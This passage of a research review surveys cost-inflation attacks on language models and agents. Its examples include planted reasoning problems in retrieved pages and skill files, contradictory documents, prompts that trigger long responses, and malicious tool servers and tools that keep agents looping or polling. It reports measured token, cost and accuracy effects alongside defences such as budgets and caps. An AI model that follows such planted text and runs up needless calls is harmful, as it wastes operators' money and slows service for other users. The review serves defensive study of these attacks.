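*Green SARC* (2026), a paper on controlling the cost of agents, also proves that keeping everything leads to quadratic growth, but it did not find such growth in 8,902 recorded chatbot conversations. It attributes this to people and well-behaved assistants not resending the full transcript every time. Chats are not tool-using agents, so the finding is weak evidence of how common the problem is among agents, but it fits the view that quadratic growth comes from the design of the host program. Similarly, according to *The Harness Effect* (2026), an agent's host program can bring the growth close to linear by compressing history, caching repeated text and storing bulky tool outputs elsewhere.

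Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that compressing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 on Claude Fable 5, an earlier and more expensive model, and takes about 26 minutes. Repeating this for every call would be impractical, so agents keep the summary and leave the original out of later inputs. The provider also hasn't cached the summary, because it is new text.

A bigger problem is that the agent may need something the summary left out. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compression service a list of 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers after compression were little better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, made far fewer errors in the same space.

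Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling old tool returns on 12 tasks with two providers. On tasks where each return repeated the facts found so far, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more than deleting old returns or replacing them with short lists of facts. On tasks that needed earlier information, the agents succeeded 2 times out of 12 with each provider after deletion, but 10 and 11 times with the lists. Shortening the history can therefore work well if the host program can identify which facts matter. This is easier in tasks with clearly defined facts, like these, than it would be in open-ended research.

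### How close the analogy is

Some researchers explicitly compare cost-inflation attacks to algorithmic complexity attacks. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack on reasoning models as "inspired by algorithmic complexity attacks", because it makes a model do unnecessary reasoning while still giving the right answer. *CloakFEM* (2026), which studies attacks on AI-written engineering simulations, cites Crosby and Wallach and describes the general pattern as a legitimate input that produces the expected output but takes disproportionate work. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) applies the idea to reasonable-sounding requests whose work grows explosively with the size of the problem. This is close to the classical attack, but the growth comes from the requested task, not the agent's loop.

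An agent loop repeats work much like a program filling a hash table in which every item collides. The program compares each new item with all the earlier ones, and the agent rereads all the earlier tool returns on each new call. For N items or calls, both totals include the term N(N − 1)/2. In the 40-call run, the tools supply 39,000 tokens, but rereading brings the number the model processes to 780,000, or 20 times as many.

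An agent that keeps its full history has quadratic growth even when it isn't under attack, whereas a hash table's work becomes quadratic only when the items collide. Outside text can make the agent do more work by raising T or N, but it doesn't change the order of growth. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. An important exception is that an injected instruction could set the agent a task that is itself explosively hard, as in *Unvalidated Trust*.

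The quadratic total for a hash table depends on the number of items, all of which the attacker has to send. For an agent, it depends on the number of calls, N, which isn't determined by the length of the outside text. The same short page could lead to two calls or 200, depending on the model's output.

*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) points out that worst-case complexity is undefined for procedures that don't always finish. An agent without a limit on calls may be such a procedure, because nothing guarantees that the model will stop. If so, its worst-case cost is undefined until someone sets a limit, whereas a hash table has a worst case for every number of items even without one.

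The attacks also differ in how repeatable they are. A set of colliding strings causes the same comparisons every time, as long as the hash function stays the same. Kumar, Roh and colleagues treat the length of a model's reasoning as random, so their attacker tries to raise its average. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the number of calls also varies without an attacker, from 7 to 18 for the same task with the same settings. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, 7 calls use 35,000 input tokens and 18 calls use 189,000.

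Quicksort with random pivots also has an unpredictable running time, so randomness alone doesn't invalidate the analogy. But a mathematician can work out quicksort's average running time from its code and prove that it holds for any list fixed before the pivots are chosen. Nobody can do this for a large language model, so researchers have to run it many times and measure the cost.

For the same reason, a worst input for an agent is harder to prepare than a set of hash collisions. The attacker can predict the cost of a long page fairly well, since it depends on the page's length and the number of remaining calls. But predicting how much reasoning or how many calls a text will cause takes trial and error on the same model or a similar one. Human intuition isn't much help. Kumar, Roh and colleagues found that problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad led to less than half as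 many reasoning tokens as a much simpler kind of puzzle. Trial and error also can't show that an expensive input is the worst one possible.

It is also unclear how much work an agent's task should take. Sorting can be measured against a known standard of n log n comparisons, but researching a market or fixing a bug has no such standard. A run of 40 calls may be four times longer than necessary, or it may have found something that a 10-call run would have missed.

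Blair and colleagues count exceeding a fixed bound in seconds or bytes as an algorithmic complexity vulnerability, even if the order of growth doesn't change, because "constants matter". They also say that an attack needs to cause only bad behaviour, not the worst case. By that standard, an agent whose cost already grows quadratically can still be vulnerable. But choosing the bound for an agent is partly a judgement about how much the task is worth.

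A better algorithm can remove some of the excess. Universal hashing does so without changing the hash table's answers. Compressing an agent's history replaces quadratic growth with linear growth, but may change the agent's answers. Better compression methods can reduce this problem only up to a limit. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that, for any set of possible later questions and any permitted error rate, every compression method needs a summary of at least a certain length. That minimum is the length of the shortest message that someone who has seen the history could send to someone else who must answer the questions.

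Compression also doesn't limit the number of calls. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes that ordinary program code run the loop and call the model only for particular steps, such as writing a summary. For the museum question, the code could open three pages and then call the model once, and no text on the pages could make it open a fourth. This works well when the programmer knows the steps in advance, but for open-ended work it prevents the model from deciding what to do next, which is the main reason to use an agent.

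A hash-table attack occupies a processor that the owner has usually already paid for. The machine has only so much processor time per day, and the harm to other users ends soon after the attack does. An agent on a metered service, however, can keep incurring charges for more computation, so the loss may be a bill that remains after the run. The two kinds of loss can overlap, since longer reasoning also delays the answer, and a hash-table attack on a rented server that expands automatically would also cost money.

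Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, studied attacks that use up memory or disk space, the older kind of harm. They used an automated search and found 36 such vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 open-source agents. One agent limited each download to 30 seconds but kept the files on disk after the session ended, so an attacker could fill the disk by starting new sessions and downloading more files.

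### A worst-case attack or a missing budget?

Arguably, the underlying problem is that the operator set no spending limit, and the remedy is a budget rather than a theory of worst-case inputs. A hard cap works whether the cause is an attacker, a software bug, a badly built website or a difficult question. It doesn't require anyone to recognise malicious text or predict how a model will respond to it. Anthropic already documents a dollar limit for individual agent sessions, in addition to the limits in its agent toolkit.

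The argument for an outside limit is stronger for agents than for hash tables. A known fix for hash tables removes most of the gap between typical and worst-case running time, so a limit on input is a second line of defence. No known fix makes an open-ended agent stop at the right time. As long as the model decides when to stop, only an outside limit guarantees a maximum cost.

The worst-case view explains how an attack differs from other expensive runs, which the missing budget does not explain. An attacker who can place one long page or control one tool may cause far more computation than it took to prepare the text, and the user may still get a correct answer and notice nothing. The operator also can't estimate this risk from ordinary runs. Gilman and colleagues mention the simplex algorithm, an optimisation method that is almost always fast in practice although very slow inputs exist.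 Its users can safely ignore those inputs because they don't come up by chance, but an operator whose agent reads text from strangers can't rely on chance, because an attacker can write such inputs deliberately.

The problem behind many classical attacks could also be called a missing budget. The web platforms that were vulnerable in 2011 didn't limit the number of form fields enough, but that doesn't explain why some sets of fields took far longer to process than others of the same size.

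A budget also doesn't remove the gap between typical and worst-case cost, because it has to be high enough for legitimate long tasks. Suppose most of an agent's runs cost $0.64, but some useful ones cost $7.36, so the operator sets a cap of $8. An attacker who pushes 1,000 ordinary runs up to the cap raises the bill from $640 to $8,000. The cap prevents an unlimited loss, but the operator still pays 12.5 times the normal amount, and some of those runs may end without an answer.

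If the host program checks spending only between calls, the last call can push the total over the cap. On Claude Fable 5.2, the excess could be as much as $12.10, so an $8 cap would only guarantee that the run costs no more than about $20. Lowering the limit on response length and capping the length of tool returns would reduce the excess.

A tighter cap restricts an attacker more but also interrupts more legitimate work. Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that can't finish a literature review because it has reached its download limit. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a fixed limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps.

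Budgets fitted to the task would leave an attacker less to gain than crude ones, but they would not replace worst-case analysis. An operator could set a small cap for a question about opening hours and a large one for a week of programming, or release more money as the agent makes progress. To set such a budget, the operator needs measurements of ordinary runs to estimate what each kind of task should cost, and worst-case analysis to find out how outside text can push the cost above that estimate.

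## Experiments that lengthen a single model response

Research on inputs that make AI models use more compute began before LLM agents, and most of it measures a single model response rather than a whole agent run.

### From cost per step to number of steps

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for inputs that make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. They compared inputs of the same size, as the classical definition of a worst case requires. On one translation model, their 15-character inputs used about 31 times as much energy as natural text of that length and took about 26 times as long. On a sentence-classification model, energy use rose by only 11%.

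Part of the increase came from unusual spellings, which split into more tokens. In one example, a typo increased a 16-character word from four tokens to seven. A translation model also repeats its computation for every token it produces, so inputs that led to long translations required especially large amounts of computation. With 50-character inputs, Shumailov and colleagues raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and some translations were thousands of characters long.

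Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and other sponge examples reduced that saving by leaving fewer zeros to skip. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) produced the same effect by tampering with training, so that the finished model wasted energy on every input while its accuracy stayed high. That attack requires control over part of the training, which someone who only controls a web page doesn't have.

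On ordinary hardware, an attacker has less to gain from making each step take more computation. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) points out that the number of multiplications in one pass through a conventional network hardly depends on the input. But a text-generating model makes a pass for every output token, so an attacker can try to increase the number of passes instead.

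*An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on* (2024) describes an early attack that lengthens a model's response. A model stops when it produces a token that marks the end of its response, so the attack uses access to the model's internals to find prompts that make this token unlikely. These prompts look like nonsense. The attack in *Crabs* (2024) works without access to the internals, by expanding a simple question into a long request for a very detailed answer. In tests covering at least 11 models, its prompts also worked on models they weren't made for.

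In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both attacks on ten newer models, including Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Responses to the Engorgio prompts averaged between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on the prompt's length, while responses to simple factual questions averaged 1,158. The original Engorgio attack tailors each prompt to a model whose internals the attacker can see, so this wasn't a fair test of it. Responses to the Crabs prompts were much longer, averaging 11,585 tokens overall and 32,285 on Claude 4.5, but the prompts themselves were about 5,200 tokens long.

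### Planted problems in retrieved text

OverThink attacks a model without prompting it directly. Kumar and colleagues planted an unrelated problem with many small steps in text that a host program retrieves to help answer a user's question. The surrounding text gives the model a plausible reason to solve the problem before answering.

The experiments tested nine models on three sets of questions: 100 factual questions from FreshQA, paired with Wikipedia pages; 100 questions about short passages from SQuAD; and 150 puzzles from MuSR based on longer stories, such as working out who committed a murder. The table gives the number of reasoning tokens under attack on FreshQA, and the increase over normal reasoning on all three sets.

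| Model | Tokens under attack, FreshQA | Increase, FreshQA | Increase, SQuAD | Increase, MuSR tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 7,150 | 13 times | 46 times | 6–10 times |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 | 13 times | 39 times | 3–6 times |
| Grok Reasoning | 10,590 | 11 times | 27 times | 7–11 times |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 3,680 | 9 times | 36 times | 5–12 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 | 6 times | 20 times | 1–2 times |
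| GPT-5 | 3,610 | 6 times | 20 times | 5–7 times |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 | 5 times | 20 times | 3 times |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 2,180 | 4 times | 35 times | 5–8 times |
| Mistral Reasoning | 3,600 | 3 times | 13 times | 3–5 times |

The FreshQA and SQuAD figures for o4-mini may be swapped, because the token counts published with them imply increases of about 37 and 8 times, respectively.

The large differences between the collections mostly reflect how much the models normally reason on each one. On o1, the planted text added about 6,400 to 7,300 reasoning tokens regardless of the task. That is a 46-fold increase on SQuAD, where o1 normally uses 160 reasoning tokens, but only a sixfold increase on the murder mysteries, where it normally uses 1,300.

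The operator's bill also grows less than the reasoning does, because the operator pays for roughly 7,300 input tokens with or without the attack. If output costs five times as much as input, the 13-fold increase in reasoning for o1 on FreshQA makes the whole call about four times as expensive. On Claude Fable 5.2, 7,000 extra output tokens would cost 28 cents. The planted text was only about 330 tokens long, so o1 produced around 20 extra tokens for each token the attacker wrote.

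Answers mostly stayed as accurate as before. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% to 80% on FreshQA and from 100% to 99% on SQuAD. Some drops were larger, such as Claude 3.7's from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, and a careful operator might notice them. The answers rarely mentioned the planted problem.

These results come from one general-purpose text that an attacker could add to any page. In a smaller test with 50 FreshQA questions, Kumar and colleagues tailored the text to the page around it and searched for problems that would make the model reason longer. GPT-5's reasoning rose from 560 tokens to about 15,500 (27.7 times as many), with no loss of accuracy.

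An attacker doesn't always need access to the victim's model to prepare the text. Text that Kumar and colleagues developed on o1 made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12 times as long, a slightly larger increase than from text developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself. The text transferred less well in other cases. Text developed on the smaller o1-mini made o1's reasoning only 2.9 times as long, compared with 18.1 times for text developed on o1.

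Researchers planted problems in the files of coding agents, using 90 small made-up projects. Planting them in a skill file was most effective. It increased reasoning by a factor of 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 in Claude Code and 12.7 in OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Kimi K2.6 model. All the finished programs passed their tests. Codex's reasoning rose by only about 600 tokens, but its output rose from 2,657 to 9,929 tokens because it wrote extra files to solve the planted problem. Counting only reasoning tokens can therefore miss much of the cost.

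Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, but their results vary by task. Under attack on FreshQA, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens and o3-mini used 2,180, while Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 and Claude 3.7 used 1,710. On SQuAD, however, GPT-5 used 2,940 and o3-mini used 4,900. Token price has a clearer effect on the cost of an attack. At the output prices they list, the FreshQA reasoning under attack costs about 4 cents on GPT-5 and 20 cents on Fable 5.

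### Defences against planted problems

Three commercial or open-source prompt-injection detectors flagged none of the OverThink text. This isn't very surprising, since they screen for attempts to make a model break its rules, and solving a maths problem doesn't require the model to break any.

Filtering the retrieved text with another model was more effective in some cases, but accuracy fell sharply. When the planted text was tailored to the page, filtering prevented the extra reasoning but also removed facts the model needed, and accuracy on MuSR fell from 60% to 30% or 40% (the paper gives both figures). With the general-purpose text, reasoning stayed about six times as long as normal and accuracy fell to zero.

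Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better than the paper's overall verdict of "largely ineffective" suggests. With the general-purpose text, it cut output from six times the normal amount to half the normal amount. With the fitted text, an increase of 1.5 times remained. Accuracy was 40–50%, compared with 60% without an attack. Cost is probably the bigger problem. Rewriting a 7,000-token web page produces about 7,000 output tokens, roughly what the attack adds on o1. The operator would pay for this on every page, including harmless ones, so paraphrasing only makes sense with a much cheaper model.

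Developers can also set some models to reason less. On o1, the lowest setting reduced reasoning under attack from 10,180 tokens to 4,940, which would save the operator about half the cost of those tokens. The attack still increased reasoning 14-fold, because the setting shortened normal reasoning too.

### Contradictory documents

*CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) planted documents whose claims and evidence contradict each other, instead of text containing a separate problem. The documents are about the user's question, so the model has reason to read them closely, and it keeps rechecking the conflicting claims. A detector that looks for irrelevant text would have trouble catching them.

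The experiments tested five commercial models on 200 numerical questions from each of two collections, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with one planted document per question. The table shows the HotpotQA results.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Increase in the average | Average increase per question | Increase with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 20.8 times | 24.8 times | 5.3–14.6 times |
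| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9 times | 20.7 times | 4.0–5.6 times |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 24.7 times | 43.5 times | 2.9–4.0 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10.4 times | 21.7 times | 5.4–8.4 times |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.6 times | 13.2 times | 2.1–4.1 times |

The two middle measures of increase use the same responses. One divides the average amount of reasoning under attack by the normal average, which shows how much total reasoning grew, the figure that matters for a bill. The other averages the ratios for individual questions, and it is higher because questions that normally need very little reasoning can have very large ratios.

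Accuracy rose under attack, for example from 72% to 81% for GPT-5.1, probably because the planted documents included the correct answer among their conflicting claims. The increases in response length were somewhat smaller on MuSiQue, between 5.3 and 21.6 times.

This setting favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues wrote each document for a question they already knew and refined it using the target model's responses. The system then retrieved the document every time. An attacker who had to guess what people would ask would presumably do worse.

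The four defences were a request to be concise, a limit of a few words per reasoning step, a suggested token budget, and a filter for untrustworthy documents. None returned reasoning to its normal length, but a one-line instruction cut Qwen-Plus's increase from 24.7 times to about 3 times. This saves a lot of money with little effort for an operator who mainly wants to reduce costs.

### Expensive prompts from users

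Someone who sends a model an expensive prompt usually pays for it. With a free account or a flat subscription, however, the provider bears the cost, and many such prompts can also slow the service for other users.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for short prompts that produce very long responses, guided only by the length of each response. In June and July 2025 they tested eight models, with responses capped at 4,096 tokens. The search reached the cap on four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, after using 10,000 tokens, and on the other four within 100,000. Their example searches cost between 2 and 44 cents. The prompts transferred poorly to other models. Those made for a small DeepSeek model mostly produced responses of fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models.

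To measure the effect on other users, Li and colleagues attacked their own servers and reduced throughput to as little as 1% of normal. On a server with four consumer graphics cards, prompts sent at ten a minute exhausted the memory after about 80. Capping responses at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the server still slowed down badly with a cap of 256. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable, and Li and colleagues consider that too short to be useful.

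This is weak evidence against response caps. Ten 256-token responses per minute come to about 43 tokens per second, so ten ordinary requests per minute for a couple of paragraphs each would also have overloaded the server. On a larger server, a scheduler that paused long responses to let other requests run kept the service available during the attack. However, it also delayed legitimate long answers, and several simultaneous attackers could still fill the queue.

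ReasoningBomb trains a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that take a lot of reasoning. The most effective version made the ten victim models produce 18,759 tokens per response on average, ranging from 2,688 on Kimi K2 to 30,924 on MiniMax-M2. GPT-5 produced 6,783, Gemini 3 produced 21,646 and Claude 4.5 produced 24,701. Detectors that checked both the prompt and the response flagged only 1.6% of the attacks on one of the models.

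Liu and colleagues emphasise the ratio of output to input, which reached 287 for their shortest prompts. But any short question with a long answer has a high ratio, even if it is harmless, and problems from a 2024 mathematics competition had a ratio of 97. Those problems led to 11,926 tokens on average, so the best attack produced only about 1.6 times as many tokens as real questions that a student might ask. A provider that can afford to answer difficult mathematics questions is therefore fairly close to affording the same number of attack prompts.

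Many attack prompts would be more serious. In a simulation with a response cap of about 32,000 tokens, attack prompts made up 10% of the traffic but used 64% of the computing time, and roughly halved the throughput for other users. By those figures, an attack prompt used about 16 times as much computing time as an ordinary one, so the result depends heavily on ordinary users mostly asking easy questions.

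A prompt that makes a model generate many tokens when a user sends it may have little effect inside a retrieved page. When Kumar and colleagues compared attacks on o1 using FreshQA, ReasoningBomb lengthened the model's reasoning by only 10–20%, while OverThink lengthened it 14.6-fold. Liu and colleagues found that an attack with planted problems produced less than half as many tokens as their own. Each group's attack did better in the setting it was designed for, so neither comparison shows which is stronger in general.

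### The limit on each call

The response cap limits how much any of these attacks can lengthen a response. In ReasoningBomb's tests, one model averaged 32,530 tokens on one set of prompts, almost exactly the cap, and repeated runs varied by only about 350 tokens. A better attack prompt could not have made those responses much longer.

Current caps are higher but still limit what one response can cost. Claude Fable 5.2 has a cap of 128,000 output tokens, so the output of one call can cost at most $5.12. The 3,900 tokens that OverThink drew from Fable 5 are about 3% of that cap. Nobody has published single-response tests of this kind on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear whether an attacker could get much closer to the limit on those models.

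Experiments with one call per question can measure how strongly a text affects a model's reasoning without the variation of an agent choosing different tools on different runs, but they can't measure how the text affects an agent's later calls. If a planted page containing a problem stays in the agent's history, the model might solve the problem once, or start over on every later call.

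## Experiments on repeated tool calls

An attacker who makes an agent take more turns can get more output than the cap on one response allows. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of malicious tool servers, the cap was 16,384 tokens per response, but the attacked agents averaged between 57,255 and 90,298 output tokens per question. The smaller average requires at least four responses, and the larger at least six.

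*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of deciding when an agent stops, and therefore how many turns it takes. Some host programs ask the model whether the task is complete. Others, like the one in the museum example, end the run when a response contains no tool call. A third group relies on an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval. Most agents in commercial use rely on one of the first two methods, both of which leave the decision to the model that has just read the outside text.

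An attacker can exploit the model's decision about when to stop. The host program or the provider enforces a response cap regardless of what the model has read, but text in a web page or tool return can affect whether the model judges the task finished. If the text makes the task look incomplete, the agent does more of what the user asked for.

### Loops that made agents fail

The first experiments of this kind were designed to stop agents from working, and any extra cost was a side effect. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents repeat an action until they reached the host program's step limit. Even without an attack, such loops were one of the most common ways agents failed.

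The main test covered 144 cases and 36 sets of tools, with a second language model simulating the tools. An added instruction to repeat actions raised the failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% with GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% with Claude 2. The agents judged whether they had failed. For the conference version, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) checked these judgements by hand and found false positives in about 1% to 2% of the cases they examined.

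These figures are weak evidence of how agents handle text from strangers, because the added instruction was part of the user's own request. Zhang and colleagues also built two working agents, one for email and one for spreadsheets. Instructions in the user's request made the email agent fail in 90% of cases and the spreadsheet agent in 85%. The email agent failed in 20% of cases when the instruction was in an incoming email, and the spreadsheet agent never failed when it was in a file. When the attacker controlled a spreadsheet agent that passed its results to an email agent, the email agent failed in 80% of cases.

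A failure rate also doesn't measure cost. A run that repeats an action 10 times counts as one failure, and so does a run that repeats it 1,000 times. In either case, the user probably notices that no answer has arrived.

Xu and colleagues measured how many steps an agent took when attacked. Their attacker can plant text in something the agent will read, but can't watch the run or change the text later. They tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 60 tasks from GAIA, a collection of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. Fixed texts multiplied the number of steps by 2.33 on average, and texts tailored to the model and the task multiplied it by 3.57, with a maximum of 25. Tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics problems, were more resistant than open-ended ones.

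Total token use rose 3.93-fold, only slightly more than the number of steps did. These runs were probably too short, or their tool returns too small, for the quadratic growth in input to dominate the total.

### Expensive runs that still give the right answer

Zhou and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, one who controls a tool server that the agent already uses. The server still does its job, but it withholds the result until the agent has made several more calls, each containing a lot of text. The model writes that text, so the provider bills it at the output price.

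The experiments tested six self-hosted models on 261 questions from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two collections of tool-use tasks. The table gives the average number of output tokens per question.

| Model | ToolBench, normal | ToolBench, attacked | Increase | BFCL, normal | BFCL, attacked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 times | 87 | 57,255 | 658 times |
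| Llama-DeepSeek | 197 | 65,546 | 333 times | 157 | 68,464 | 436 times |
| Llama 3.3 | 260 | 81,830 | 315 times | 195 | 77,052 | 395 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 times | 389 | 67,656 | 174 times |
| Qwen3 | 638 | 65,273 | 102 times | 770 | 67,585 | 88 times |
| Seed | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 times | 950 | 90,298 | 95 times |

The largest amplification factor, 658, comes from the test with the smallest output under attack, in which Mistral Large produced 57,255 tokens instead of its usual 87. Seed has the lowest factor, about 66, although it produced 85,037 tokens under attack, almost 50% more than Mistral Large. Across the tests, output length varies by a factor of only 1.6 under attack and by a factor of 15 normally. The amplification factor therefore mostly reflects how short the model's normal output was.

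Zhou and colleagues describe the 658-fold increase as an increase in cost, but the figure leaves out input tokens. Suppose a run starts with 3,000 tokens of input, as in the museum example, and normally takes one tool call and an answer. Under attack, the agent makes five long tool calls before answering. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, without caching and ignoring the short tool returns, the normal run costs about 5 cents, nearly all of it for input. The attacked run costs $3.81, with $2.29 for output and $1.52 for input. That is about 74 times as much, which is still a serious increase.

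Agents under attack usually still gave the right answer. They succeeded on 84% to 100% of the questions without an attack, depending on the model and collection, and on 76% to 96% with one. The drop ranged from 2 to 19 percentage points. The true drop in accuracy may be smaller, because Zhou and colleagues counted an attacked run as successful only if the agent had also made the long calls. An operator monitoring accuracy might notice the larger drops but would probably miss the smaller ones.

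A simpler, handwritten version of the attack also produced long runs, with averages between 32,853 and 71,032 output tokens, but its success rate was usually between 50% and 64%. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also tried OverThink's planted problems, which never raised the average above 15,426 tokens, even when repeated over several tool calls.

The attack also consumed energy and memory, which affects operators who run models on their own hardware and don't pay by the token. Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560. For Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, it went from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours. With the server processing 25 questions at a time, the memory reserved for conversations in progress was normally less than 1% full, but peak use under attack was between 35% and 74%. The attack also slowed service for other users, with a harmless job on the same server running 35% to 66% more slowly.

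Zhou and colleagues used a simulator with fixed tool results, and each question needed only one tool. They removed the few questions for which the agent didn't normally call the tool. They warn that results may differ in commercial agents and in longer tasks with several tools. The factors would probably be lower in longer tasks, since a task that normally takes 40 calls has a much higher baseline.

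### Tools that send the agent in circles

A malicious tool can be one that the task doesn't need. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 malicious tools to sets of ordinary ones. These tools recommend further steps, such as checking or refining the answer, which eventually lead back to a tool the agent has already called. Each step can look reasonable, but an agent that follows every recommendation never finishes.

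The experiments used a simple research agent with 100 ordinary tools and Qwen-Code, a coding agent in real use, with 44. The table shows the average results for Qwen-Code on seven programming problems.

| Model | Normal tokens | Tokens with malicious tools | Increase in tokens | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 times | 2.6 times |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 times | 27.5 times |
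| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 times | 9.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 times | 7.1 times |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 times | 10.4 times |

These totals include both input and output tokens, so the 142-fold increase isn't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' 658-fold increase. GLM-4.6's 101-fold increase probably adds far more cost than either. If all 33.8 million tokens were input tokens billed at Claude Fable 5.2's price, they would cost $270 without caching and about $7 with almost perfect caching.

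GLM-4.6 used 123 million tokens on one problem, which was about half of its total and 971 times the normal number. The host program stopped this run and several other extreme ones when they exhausted a budget, and they produced no answer. The averages therefore depend on these few runs.

That budget was large, allowing up to 1,000 turns per session and 20 tool calls in a row within each turn. In the records of real use described earlier, only about 1% of user messages led to 100 or more model calls. A limit near 100 calls would presumably have stopped the worst runs much sooner, but it would not have prevented the smaller increases.

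Increases were smaller in the research agent, at most 14.6-fold. On science questions, most models' accuracy hardly changed while their token use rose between 2.5-fold and 10.8-fold. The attack reduced accuracy much more on programming problems, where three models solved fewer than 10%. Lee and colleagues suggest that programming and mathematics need repeated checking, which gives the malicious tools more chances to redirect the agent. Some agents ran out of budget before finishing, and others spoiled a correct solution by continuing to revise it.

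Making the model reason more briefly didn't prevent the loops. Lee and colleagues suppressed words such as "wait" and "verify", which often come before further reasoning, but token use still rose by up to 15.4 times. As the formula for total input would predict, shorter responses do little to reduce the token use that comes from the number of calls.

The malicious tools often had a greater effect alongside 100 ordinary tools than on their own. For GLM-4.7 on programming problems, the increase was 14.6-fold with the ordinary tools and 7.6-fold without them. Lee and colleagues suspect that ordinary calls make the repetition less obvious to the model. A simpler explanation is that each extra call also resends the descriptions of 100 more tools, which lengthens the input on every turn of the loop. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

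Lee and colleagues sampled ten programming problems but kept only the seven that every model could normally solve. On very hard problems, models sometimes went into long loops without any attack, which would have obscured the effect of the tools. The researchers also left out commercial models such as Claude and GPT, because deliberately causing loops on those services might have broken the providers' terms.

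### Waiting for work that never finishes

Accurate tool output can also lead an agent to keep making calls. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who is a customer of a business-software company that offers an agent. The attacker makes an ordinary request, asks the agent to confirm that background work has finished, and supplies a tool that reports the status of that work. If customers pay a flat subscription, the company pays for the extra calls.

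In one test, the agent had to create a channel in a workplace chat service, post a welcome message, and confirm that the team directory had finished updating. New updates kept arriving in the simulated directory, so the tool correctly reported that the work was still pending. The agent created the channel, posted the message, and then checked the directory repeatedly.

With Qwen3.8-27B, the number of tool calls rose from 5 to 200 in all three repetitions, and stopped there only because the host program allowed at most 200 iterations. On the same task with a limit of 40, the number rose from 5 to 40, an eightfold increase instead of a fortyfold one. For an agent that never stops by itself, the amplification factor is roughly the limit divided by the normal number of calls, so it depends more on the limit than on the strength of the attack.

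The control runs show that the repetition depended on the new request, the added tool, and updates that kept arriving. When the background work had already finished, the agent checked once and ended normally after five calls. When ten updates arrived and then stopped, it ended normally after 37 calls. With the original request, it made four calls and never used the added tool. With the new request but without the tool, it made only seven calls.

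Yu and colleagues also changed the tool so that it reported only whether the updates present at the first check had finished. The agent then stopped by itself after 22 calls, even though newer updates were still arriving. A tool that reports accurately can therefore cause far less waiting if it measures progress towards a fixed target.

Whether the agent was wasting effort in these runs is debatable. The request required confirmation, and the directory had not finished updating. Yu and colleagues tested for success by checking for the channel and a message, but not for this extra condition. Software often checks a status repeatedly (polling), which takes an ordinary program very little computation. An agent, however, makes a new model call for each check and may have to reread its whole history. A better agent would probably wait between checks, or report that the update was still in progress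 and stop.

The table shows the ratio of tool calls made under attack to those made without an attack, for four models on selected tasks from several collections. For AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated everyday apps, the ratio is based on requests to the apps instead.

| Task collection | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nemotron 3 Super | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 40.0 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 5.2 |
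| STATE-Bench | 28.5 | 21.4 | 21.2 | 5.5 |
| Enterprise-Worlds | 26.7 | 25.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| WorkBench | 60.0 | 60.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| Toolathlon | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| AppWorld (app requests) | 9.3 | 21.7 | 21.5 | 93.9 |

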